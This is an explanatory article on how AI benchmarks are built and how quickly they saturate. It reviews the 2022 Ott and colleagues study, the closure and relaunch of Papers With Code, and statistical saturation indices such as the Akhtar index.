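# How AI benchmarks are created and how fast they saturate

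## What benchmark saturation means and where the data come from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish its score. Because every model is tested on the same tasks, researchers can compare scores to see which model did better and how the best result has changed over the years. Many benchmarks stop being useful for this soon after release because the top models all score close to the best result the test allows, and the small gaps between them stop meaning much. Researchers call this saturation.

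*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the widest attempt to chart saturation across the field. It draws on published results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision (software that interprets images and video) and natural language processing, or NLP (software that handles human language).

### Scores, floors and ceilings

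GLUE, a well-known NLP benchmark, bundles nine language-understanding tasks. Its creators keep the test data private and provide a server that evaluates each entry. Each entry receives a single overall score, the unweighted average of its task scores. *State-of-the-Art*, an essay on the culture of benchmarking, describes this choice of average as somewhat arbitrary.

One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An item might read: "The ferry left Dover an hour late. Does it follow that the ferry left on time?" The answer in the key is "no", so a model that answers "no" gets the point. A model that gets 860 of 1,000 such items right has an accuracy of 86%. Accuracy is the metric here, the quantity that the benchmark reports. For some other metrics, such as error rate, lower is better.

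A score of 86% looks like most of the way from nothing to perfection, but a useless model doesn't land at zero. Suppose the key has "yes" for half the items and "no" for the other half, and a model ignores the sentences and answers "yes" with probability *q*. It will be right on a share *q* of the "yes" items and a share 1 − *q* of the "no" items, so its expected accuracy is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

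whatever *q* is. A coin-flipper gets 50%, and so does a model that always answers "yes". This is why Ott and colleagues put the floor, the score that marks a plainly unimpressive result, at 50% for a balanced test with two possible answers. On an unbalanced test the floor depends on the mix. If nine answers in ten are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 90% without reading anything.

The ceiling, the best score a benchmark allows in practice, can be below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items are mislabelled. A model that answers every item correctly will then score 96%. A model could score higher only by matching the labellers' mistakes, either by luck or because it had learned their habits, so a score of 98% would be suspicious. With a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 96%, the model at 86% has covered 36 of the 46 usable percentage points,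 or about 78% of the real range.

Nobody knows the true floor and ceiling of most benchmarks. Ott and colleagues point out that, ideally, someone would go through every test by hand, run a trivially simple algorithm to find the floor and have human experts set the ceiling. Such data don't exist for the vast majority of benchmarks, so the 2022 study based its scale on reported results. Human performance isn't a safe ceiling either. Several NLP systems scored above human level soon after a test came out, and later analysis often traced this to artefacts, accidental regularities in the test data that revealed the answers but didn't help on data from elsewhere.

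### Why a record stops moving

The state of the art (SOTA) on a benchmark is the best result reported up to a given date, and the SOTA curve is the sequence of those records. If successive models score 70, 78, 75, 84 and 83, the curve runs 70, 78, 84. It can never fall, because it leaves out results that don't set a record. It stays flat until someone reports a better result, even if models are improving in the meantime.

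Some curves climb steadily for years, as the one for the image-classification benchmark ImageNet did. Others rise early and then halt, and Ott and colleagues give UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in video, as their example. They name three possible causes for such a halt:

- The technology has stalled. There is room above the record, and researchers are trying, but no available method gets there.
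- Researchers have lost interest. Better models may well exist, but nobody runs them on this test or reports the result.
- The benchmark has reached its ceiling. This is saturation proper, and no improvement in the models can lift the curve any further.

Of these conditions, only saturation is a reason to replace a benchmark. A benchmark in the first condition is still good, and arguably the most useful kind, because it tests a problem that current methods can't solve. A benchmark in the second may be sound and only need someone to run current models on it.

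The curve alone doesn't show whether progress stopped because of saturation, a technical obstacle or a loss of interest. If the record stands at 70% and the ceiling is somewhere near 96%, saturation is not the explanation. A steady supply of new entries that all fall short of the record suggests a technical obstacle, while a lack of new entries suggests that researchers have moved on. Near the ceiling, the causes are harder to separate because researchers have little to gain from submitting more results, so saturation and loss of interest tend to occur together. The saturation index that Akhtar and others published in 2026 instead uses whether the scores of the five best models lie within measurement error of one another.

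A benchmark can look saturated and still see sharp gains later. On the PROTEINS benchmark, the record barely moved for a long stretch and then rose sharply, which Ott and colleagues interpret as a possible late breakthrough on that type of task. Someone who looked at the curve during the flat stretch could not have foreseen the jump and could easily have called the benchmark saturated.

### What goes wrong when a saturated benchmark stays in use

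A saturated benchmark does little harm if everyone stops using it. Ott and colleagues think it is perhaps more of a problem when researchers keep using it, because the scores become misleading.

One problem with saturation is that the benchmark no longer registers real progress. If the best score so far is 95% and the highest achievable score is 96%, even a much better model can gain only one point.

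Another is statistical. Take two models that score 95% and 96% on 1,000 items. Treating the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so a one-point lead is well within what chance would produce. It would take roughly 3,400 items to put the same lead at two standard errors. In the middle of the scale the same 1,000 items do fine: a model at 70% beats one at 60% by nearly five standard errors. Measurement error is in fact somewhat smaller near the top, but the room for real differences shrinks much faster. (Comparing the models item by item helps, though usually not enough to rescue a lead this small.)

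The last reason is that once a model has gained all the points it can through general ability, it can only raise its score further by fitting the peculiarities of the particular test. Ott and colleagues warn that this over-optimisation increasingly drives the remaining progress. Such gains don't carry over to other data, but they still raise the published score, so a reader who sees a new record infers that the model is better.

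Researchers usually respond to saturation by creating a new benchmark, so a field often goes through a series of them. For example, CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 categories, continued to distinguish between models for longer than the ten-category CIFAR-10, and VQA, a set of questions about pictures, got a second version.

### What researchers had counted before 2022

Before the 2022 study, nobody had measured how such chains behave across the whole field. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, tracked one or two benchmarks for each type of task, such as ImageNet for image classification and SQuAD for language understanding, and compared the results with human performance. According to Ott and colleagues, its 2021 edition reported that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening and that language models were outpacing the available tests of question answering and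 language understanding. This was early evidence of saturation, but the editors had picked the benchmarks for their prominence, and prominent benchmarks attract far more effort than most.

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied who sets the records on 25 popular benchmarks. They linked about 2,000 results to the people and institutions behind them. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed different kinds of organisation and kept working on a benchmark over time were more likely to improve the state of the art. These were mostly American or Asian universities working with companies such as Google or Facebook. The researchers stated that their findings can't be extrapolated beyond the benchmarks they selected.

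*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracks the use of benchmark datasets from 2015 to 2020 and documents that research concentrated on fewer and fewer of them. A handful of high-profile organisations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and their dominance increased over the period. Researchers also used some of these datasets for tasks they weren't built for. NLP was the exception, as its researchers made more new datasets for specific tasks than those in the average field.

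If a field works on only a few datasets, those will saturate quickly, while the rest may show flat curves simply because hardly anyone uses them. A count of flat curves that ignores popularity would mix saturated benchmarks with neglected ones.

### Papers With Code, the source behind the counts

Studies of many benchmarks depend on results that someone has already collected, because published scores are scattered over many thousands of papers. Most of this research used Papers With Code, a community-driven website that started in 2018. The site linked papers to the code that implemented them and to their reported results, which it arranged in leaderboards by task. Anyone could add scores, including a paper's own authors, and a tool extracted result tables from papers automatically. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took their 25 benchmarks from the site, and the 2022 study took all 3,765 of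 its benchmarks from an export dated 30 July 2022.

The site was never complete. Ott and colleagues estimated that it held only about a third of the record-setting results for a sample of datasets. They thought this was enough for aggregate analysis, and cited earlier work that had found the site's coverage of the literature good, though it favoured recent papers somewhat and the missing papers were mostly little cited. These findings are compatible because the site could include a paper without all of its scores. For an individual benchmark, though, a two-thirds gap is serious, because progress can look flat when nobody has entered the new records.

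Papers With Code joined Facebook in December 2019, according to Facebook AI's April 2020 post, *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the move came with assurances that the site would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

Meta, formerly Facebook, closed Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* gives the most exact date, 24 or 25 July, but CodeSOTA offers a replacement and so has an interest in the story. Meta seems to have made no public announcement. Visitors were redirected to Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud, a contributor who had uploaded datasets for a shared task on bacteria, reports looking for them there. They were missing,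 and Arnaud could find no explanation from either side.

In a 2026 thread on Hacker News, a technology forum, a user who claims to have handled the acquisition and then managed the team at Facebook wrote that the company abandoned the original mission and let the resource "rot". This is the closest thing to an insider's account, but it is one person's recollection, posted under a username. It is consistent with how the site declined before it disappeared, and if it is accurate, the data from the last months or years are sparser than the earlier data.

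Hugging Face did not at first replace what had been lost. Its *Changelog* (2025) for 28 July announces a page of trending papers, ranked by recent activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site. This ranking measures attention, not who holds a record. López-Moreno and colleagues add that Hugging Face accepted benchmark results only for models publicly available on its platform and compatible with its evaluation tools, whereas Papers With Code had accepted results from anywhere.

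A closer successor appeared in May 2026, when Niels Rogge, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, relaunched Papers With Code at a new address. Anyone can submit a paper, even one that exists only as a blog post or a code repository, and AI then adds the task labels, the code link and the evaluation results. A week after launch, the site held about 3,000 results (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). Rogge said on Hacker News that AI agents parse the papers and build the leaderboards, that he was checking the results himself for the time being, and that he had so far covered only high-impact papers he knew to be state of the art. *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) described the site's new search engine in August, when the project was still under active development.

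### Repeating the count today

The 2022 analysis by Ott and colleagues could be repeated with data up to July 2025. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Its README describes the files as a copy of the site's official data from the end of July. Given this archive, López-Moreno and colleagues' description of the loss of historical benchmark tables and leaderboards as not fully recoverable seems too pessimistic about the results themselves. Ott and colleagues also deposited their curated data and code, so someone could check the 2022 figures directly and then apply the same method to three more years of results, though they would have to clean up the new entries by hand.

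The data series breaks after July 2025. Joining the archive to the new site would make many curves go flat in the same month, and none of the three causes would explain it. The new site also starts with high-impact, record-setting papers. In the 2022 data, about half of all benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time, and the new site will leave out most benchmarks like these. A count based on it would therefore overstate how actively benchmarks are used and miss those that researchers had abandoned. AI extraction may eventually fix the coverage, because it can read papers at a scale that volunteers couldn't. But a misread table can create a false record, which keeps the SOTA curve too high until someone corrects it, and a single engineer can check only a limited number of records.

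The new site's future is not assured either. Ott and colleagues advised benchmark creators to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers With Code, but the site closed within three years of that advice. Its successor depends on Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia is set to buy for $12.9 billion, as Nusca reported in *It's official* (2026). Anyone starting a new count would be wise to save a dated copy of the data first.

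## How the 2022 study mapped 3,765 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues used the Papers With Code export of 30 July 2022. Each entry had a model, a dataset, a metric and a score. Before they could compare entries, they had to sort them by task, merge duplicate metric names and put the scores on one scale.

The version of the study published in *Nature Communications* in November 2022 is the better one to quote. It covers 947 tasks, with 1,318 language benchmarks and 2,447 vision benchmarks. The preprint by Ott and colleagues covered only 1,688 benchmarks in 406 tasks, using data exported in June 2021. In the published paper, the methods section gives mid-2021 as the end of the record data, while the results section gives mid-2022. The earlier date seems to be left over from the older data.

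### From raw entries to record curves

The sorted data form the Intelligence Task Ontology, or ITO, a database that links every result to its model, dataset, task and paper. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes how a script imported the entries and two of the researchers then spent several months arranging the tasks into a hierarchy. The hierarchy has 16 broad classes at the top, such as language, vision and audio, with narrower tasks below them. A task can have more than one parent, so answering questions about a picture belongs to both language and vision. A typical entry gives the score of DeBERTa-1.5B, a language model, on Words in Context, a dataset for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

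The metric names needed more cleaning. Contributors had entered more than 800 different names, sometimes over 60 for the same metric. These variants would have split one benchmark's curve into several short ones, each seemingly abandoned after a result or two. Blagec and colleagues drew up a standard list and matched every name to it.

Ott and colleagues then adjusted the metrics so that a higher value always meant a better result. Suppose the successive error rates on a benchmark are 12%, 9% and 7%. A program that treats higher values as better will keep 12% as the record and draw a flat line, although the models have improved twice. The direction was clear for 662 metrics. Contributors had used another 87 in conflicting ways, and the team resolved the conflicts by hand.

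### Measuring each gain against the benchmark's own history

Since nobody knows the true floor and ceiling of most benchmarks, the team scaled each gain by the total gain on the same benchmark. Let *A* be the first result (the "anchor"), *M* the latest and highest record, and *R*ᵢ the *i*-th record. The relative improvement is

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*), for *i* > 1.

Take a benchmark with records of 55, 60, 64 and 66. Here *M* − *A* is 11, so the three gains of 5, 4 and 2 points become 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. Apart from rounding, they add up to 1, and this is true of every benchmark. When the gains are added together, each record between the first and the last cancels out:

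(*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₁ = *M* − *A*,

and dividing by *M* − *A* leaves 1.

The measure therefore does not show the size of the total gain. Records of 95.5, 96.0, 96.4 and 96.6 give the same three values as the example above, although the total gain is 1.1 points instead of 11. The measure also does not show how far the latest record is from the highest achievable score, because the latest record always counts as the top of the scale. A record of 66 might be the highest achievable score, or it might be 30 points below it.

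Old values also change when new results come in. If a fifth model scores 77, *M* − *A* doubles to 22, the earlier gains shrink to 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09, and the new gain is 0.50. Because the gains always add up to 1, the average gain is smaller on benchmarks with more records. It is 0.5 with three records and 0.05 with 21.

Each task has a row on the team's maps, where a dash marks the first result on a benchmark and a coloured icon marks each later gain. The icon's colour shows the relative improvement. When a task had several gains in one month, the team kept only the largest. The maps are useful for seeing when researchers set records on a task, but are a poor guide to how much the models improved.

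### Three shapes of curve

To group the curves by shape, the team used a self-organising map, a simple neural network that sorts data by similarity. It starts with a few random template curves. The program repeatedly picks a real curve, finds the template most like it and shifts that template slightly towards it. After 50,000 rounds the templates have settled into typical shapes, and each real curve belongs with its nearest template. Only curves with at least five entries over at least a year went in, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark with several metrics has several curves.) They fell into three groups:

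- 460 curves, or 43%, grew more or less continuously.
- 378 curves, or 35%, came close to their highest value early and gained little afterwards.
- 241 curves, or 22%, stalled and then jumped.

The paper counts the last two groups in "benchmarks", but the three numbers add up to 1,079, so they must be counts of curves. One benchmark can appear in two groups, for example if its accuracy flattened early while another metric kept rising.

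The team also searched for the real curves closest to three ideal ones, after rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 and resampling it to a common length. A straight line represented steady growth. The function −1/*x* from *x* = 1 to *x* = 50, with more than half of its rise in the first of 49 steps, represented early saturation. The same function from *x* = −50 to *x* = −1, which rises most steeply at the end, represented a late breakthrough.

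Ott and colleagues conclude in their abstract that a large fraction of benchmarks "quickly trends towards near-saturation", but the clusters provide little evidence for this.

The 35% share is a substantial minority, but the shape of a curve can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. In the cluster descriptions, "ceiling" means the highest result anyone had reported, so every stalled curve is close to it. The team's name for the group, "saturation/stagnation", is the safer wording.

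The paper also doesn't define "quickly" in months or years. Once the curves are scaled to the same length, a benchmark that flattened after three months of a one-year history looks the same as one that flattened after two years of an eight-year history.

Most benchmarks had too few results for this analysis. The clusters include only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks (17%), and this selection could bias the result in either direction. It left out benchmarks that nobody adopted, but also any that models solved so fast that researchers moved on within a year.

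The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, a news report on the preprint, said that most benchmarks quickly stagnate or saturate. The published clusters don't support that. A version of the preprint with the smaller set of benchmarks put 101 of 292 curves (also 35%) in the flattening group.

### A benchmark's life, year by year

The study's other main chart, the lifecycle map, puts every benchmark into one of four classes each year. Ott set out the rules in a post for netidee, which funded the project:

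- New: the benchmark has its first result.
- Reporting a record: someone sets at least one new record on an established benchmark.
- No record: an established benchmark has no results that year, or only results below the record.
- Disbanded: the benchmark has no results from that year on.

Suppose a benchmark has its first result in 2016, a new record in 2017, a weaker result in 2018 and nothing after that. It counts as new in 2016, as having a new record in 2017, as having no new record in 2018 and as disbanded from 2019.

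The last class is reliable only if the data for the latest years are complete. In an export, a benchmark that researchers have dropped looks the same as one whose new results nobody has entered yet. When the team used the mid-2021 export, the number of disbanded benchmarks rose in 2020. With the mid-2022 export, the peak was in 2021. Because the peak moved forward a year with the data, it is probably in large part an artefact of the cutoff. The team acknowledged the cutoff's influence in both versions.

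*ChatPD* (2025), a paper on a system that uses a language model to link papers to datasets, points to the same lag. It reports that Papers With Code had relatively low coverage of newly published papers because it relied partly on volunteers. The map also leaves out many young benchmarks because its filter drops any benchmark with fewer than three results in at least one metric.

### Trends in language and vision

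In both fields, the number of benchmarks in the data began to rise in 2013, and growth in the number with new records sped up in 2017 and 2018. The early part of this rise should be read with some caution, because *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that Papers With Code had limited coverage of papers from before 2015.

New language benchmarks multiplied from 2015 to 2018, especially for question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. Benchmarks for many other tasks followed in 2018 and 2019. Fewer appeared in 2020, and those concentrated on inference and reasoning, which Ott and colleagues attribute to the models' growing abilities. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks had no new records, and no type of task stood out among them. Large relative improvements were slightly concentrated around 2018 and 2019. The team suggest that language models improved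 sharply then, while benchmark scores still had room to rise.

Vision started earlier, with intense work on image classification already under way in 2013, followed by 3D vision from 2016, image generation from 2017 and few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) in 2018 and 2019. Even in older tasks such as image classification and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a picture, researchers were still setting records well into 2021. Otherwise the team found no simple pattern in vision. They think one reason for sudden bursts is that methods move between fields, as when researchers applied convolutional networks from vision to text and later brought the transformer, a design from language processing, into vision.

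The apparent slowdown in 2020 is the least certain of these trends. Ott (2022), in *The waves of progress in AI*, warned that missing recent data could explain why fewer benchmarks had new records in 2020. In that earlier analysis, growth in the number of active benchmarks seemed to be slowing in vision but not in language. In the published version, which used newer data, the stagnation was more marked in language.

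### Which benchmarks researchers adopted

Of the 3,765 benchmarks, 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. The share was about the same in language (50%) and vision (52%). A benchmark with one or two entries may be new, or the site may lack the rest of its results. The Decoder was therefore too harsh when it took the preprint's figure of 66% to mean that the remaining third were unused and therefore useless.

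Use was very uneven even among datasets of the same age. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% accounted for as many papers as all the rest combined. In vision, the figure was 21%. Across datasets of all ages, the figures were 10% in language and 5% in vision. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* reports a consistent result using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020, the median coefficient across tasks was 0.60.

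To find out what popular datasets have in common, Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets from the 2018 group with 20 that hardly anyone had used:

| Attribute | Popular | Unpopular | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task types (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |
| Institutions involved (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |
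| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |

The leaderboard comparison rests on seven datasets in one group and none in the other. The team ran seven one-sided tests without correcting for their number, including one on the number of publications, which differed by design. A simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007. At that threshold, the leaderboard result remains significant, the result for the number of task types is borderline, and the results for sub-benchmarks and top institutions are no longer significant.

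Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The count of task types includes uses that a dataset's creators never planned, so a dataset may have more task types because it is popular. As the team notes, datasets with leaderboards may also have been more elaborate and easier to use to begin with. The comparison is a reasonable source of hypotheses about adoption, and the leaderboard finding is the best supported of them.

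### How many records were missing

The estimate that Papers With Code held about a third of all records comes from a small audit. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, ten from each field, and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers, and 14 of these (3.84%) contained a result that was a record at the time. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain one. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, about 33% of the estimated 291.

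The coverage estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 14 papers. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 is about 2.3% to 6.3%, or 175 to 480 papers with records. From sampling error alone, coverage could therefore be anywhere from roughly 20% to 55%.

According to the description of the method, the annotators looked for records that Papers With Code did not already contain, which raises another doubt. If all 14 were missing from the site, the 291 would include only missing records. The total would then be 291 + 95 = 386, and the coverage about 25%.

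The audit also began with datasets already on the site, so it couldn't detect benchmarks that the site lacked. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, checked how many text datasets were missing. They took 500 papers from leading conferences between 2013 and 2022 and found 622 different text datasets, of which Papers With Code listed 172, just over a quarter. The missing ones included most datasets from shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem. Most of the 622 appeared only once in the sample, though, so the site probably listed a larger share of the datasets that researchers used often.

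Gaps like these can also put a curve in the wrong cluster. A benchmark whose record rose steadily for five years will seem to have stalled and then jumped if the site lacks the entries for the middle years. Some of the 241 curves in the last cluster may be there for this reason.

### What the team recommended

Ott and colleagues advise creators to make benchmarks that researchers can use for many tasks and that include several sub-benchmarks of different types. They expect such benchmarks to attract users, and to saturate more slowly because a narrowly specialised model can't master every part. Their data bear only on the first expectation, since the comparison of 40 datasets measured popularity and not lifespan. SuperGLUE, a bundle of eight language tests, counts against the second. It came out in August 2019, and by early 2021 systems from Google and Microsoft had beaten its human baseline,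 according to The Decoder.

They also recommend a public leaderboard that shows several metrics side by side, because a single overall score can lead developers to optimise for it. Another option is a "living" benchmark that its creators keep updating, though they are unsure whether enough people would find this practical.

Finally, they advise basing benchmarks on pressing real uses instead of whatever data are easy to get. In an earlier study, members of the team compared clinicians' needs with the available medical benchmarks. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, but there were no benchmarks for either.

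For the same reason, they presented the study mainly as an account of how researchers use benchmarks, and only secondarily as evidence of what AI can do. A record score doesn't show how useful a model will be in practice, and they considered research linking particular scores to real-world effects very undeveloped.

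## How to test whether a benchmark is saturated and how soon it happened

Researchers need a rule for judging whether a benchmark is saturated from its scores on a given date, because the shape of its record curve isn't enough to tell. The usual rules are a fixed pass mark, human-level performance, and a statistical tie among the best models. The same benchmark can be saturated under one rule but not another.

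### A fixed pass mark

The simplest rule is to count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches a chosen score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) sets that score at 80% accuracy. It collects the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their own models on 52 reasoning benchmarks. On 27 of them, at least one model had reached 80%.

Of those 25 benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025, eight in 2024, and two, both video tests, earlier. At most 37 of the 52 benchmarks can therefore date from before 2025, and models had not reached 80% on ten of these, which is at least 27%. That share is too large to support Deveci and Ataman's conclusion that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025.

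They also noticed that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. If companies drop a benchmark at 78%, it stays on the unpassed list even though later models might pass it.

A bigger problem is that the same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, models add features to real software projects, and automated tests check the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and later audited it. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

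OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

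If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. Even a model that solved every sound task would then score below 80%, so the benchmark would never count as saturated.

But the record was already higher than that, at 80.3%, or 587 passed tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions because their tests check too little of the requested feature, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. Other tests require details that the prompt omits, which a model might get right by luck or because it saw the project's code in training. Models can therefore score above the 70% figure, but such scores are poor evidence of extra skill.

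Whether a model passes a saturation threshold can also depend on how refusals are scored. The testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when another model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Only the first score is above an 80% threshold.

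### Human level and statistical ties

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) decided against using human performance to test for saturation. Good human baselines are often missing, and teams measure them inconsistently. A benchmark can also still distinguish between models that score above human level. For example, if people average 80% on a 1,000-item test and two models score 85% and 95%, the gap between the models is more than seven standard errors.

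By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. The conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 as an example.

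Models can also tie because they are equally good, even on a benchmark with plenty of room for higher scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between top models is shrinking, and that the best Chinese models have almost caught up with the best American ones.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express the tie as a number between 0 and 1. Each answer is right or wrong, so for a score *s*, written as a fraction, the variance per item is *s*(1 − *s*). Averaging over the test's *n* items gives a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

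They then replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, *n*^0.5, or √*n*. Their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and very low index values. Because the variances of two independent scores add, the standard error of the gap between the best model (*s*₁) and the fifth best (*s*₅) is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].

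The index *S* depends on the size of the gap relative to that error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows, *S* falls towards 0. The team calls values of 0.9 and above very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

Suppose the best model scores 98% on a 500-item test and the fifth scores 96%. The result depends heavily on the exponent applied to *n*:

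| Exponent | Effective items | SE (points) | *R* | *S* | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 22.4 | 5.1 | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 1 (full *n*) | 500 | 1.1 | 1.86 | 0.03 | Low |

Even in the last row, the two models are statistically tied, because a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% confidence level. An *R* of 1.96 gives an *S* of about 0.02, so nearly every benchmark in the "low" category has a tie at the top by this criterion.

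Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of them. Its top five models spanned 11.4 points, which gives an *R* of 1.23 and an *S* of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues write that it retains strong discriminative power. Their default index doesn't establish this, but they are right, because the 11.4-point gap is nearly nine standard errors when calculated with all 2,500 items.

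The smaller exponent can still be defended. The scores of five equally good models will differ somewhat by luck, and if their errors are independent, the gap between first and fifth will average about 1.6 standard errors. With the full *n*, that gap gives an *S* of about 0.07, so a benchmark with five equally good models would usually land in the "low" category. With √*n* and 500 items, the same gap gives about 0.89.

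The team checked how much these choices matter. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0 left only 23.3% of benchmarks in the same category, and changing it to 1 left 18.3%. The benchmarks' ranking changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 with the original ranking. The index is therefore better for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

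*S* also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Like the 2022 clusters, it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. If the best and fifth models score 51% and 49% on a 500-item test, *S* is 0.98. It would be lower if they scored 98% and 96%, because the standard error is largest for scores near 50%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tight clustering at a low score doesn't mean models have solved the task.

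### Results for 60 language benchmarks

To choose their sample, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, and required those taken from the reports to appear in at least five of them. They then added some from the research literature to fill gaps. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

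Of these, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9. The share with an *S* of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks under 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months, but the age trend was not statistically significant.

The team also tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate sooner:

| Expected to saturate sooner | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test data | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
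| English only | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Items not written by people | Expert, crowdsourced, synthetic and mixed | Expert-made less saturated at similar ages |
| Closed answers, such as multiple choice | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used | Age, citations, use in developers' reports | No significant link with use after adjusting for age |
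| Templated questions | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |

The firmest advice, that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, is based on the result for private test sets. That result covers only four private benchmarks, too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 7% of the time if private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%. The data are compatible with private test sets giving no protection against saturation or a good deal of it.

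According to the abstract, expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation, but this finding is also fragile. The curation groups differed significantly in age, with the synthetic benchmarks mostly recent. One of the team's own examples, MATH-500, is expert-made yet has an *S* of 0.92. The team names ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that has lasted, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has since scored 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3.

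In a regression that combined all these factors, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression explained 88% of the variation in *S*, but it used nine kinds of predictor, plus interactions, on only 60 benchmarks, so it may be partly overfitted.

The link with test size also comes partly from the formula. If the best and fifth scores are 98% and 96%, *S* is 0.93 with 100 items and 0.50 with 10,000. The correlation would therefore appear even if test size had no effect on how quickly models improved. The advice to use more items is still sound, because a larger test makes small differences easier to detect.

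### A second index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rated 158 benchmarks using results from 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index gives roughly equal weight to three qualities:

- Discrimination combines the spread of scores with the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2% of the observed range.
- Anti-saturation is mostly the distance between the average score and 100%, with stronger models counting for more in the average.
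- Impact is the share of models that report a result, again weighted by strength.

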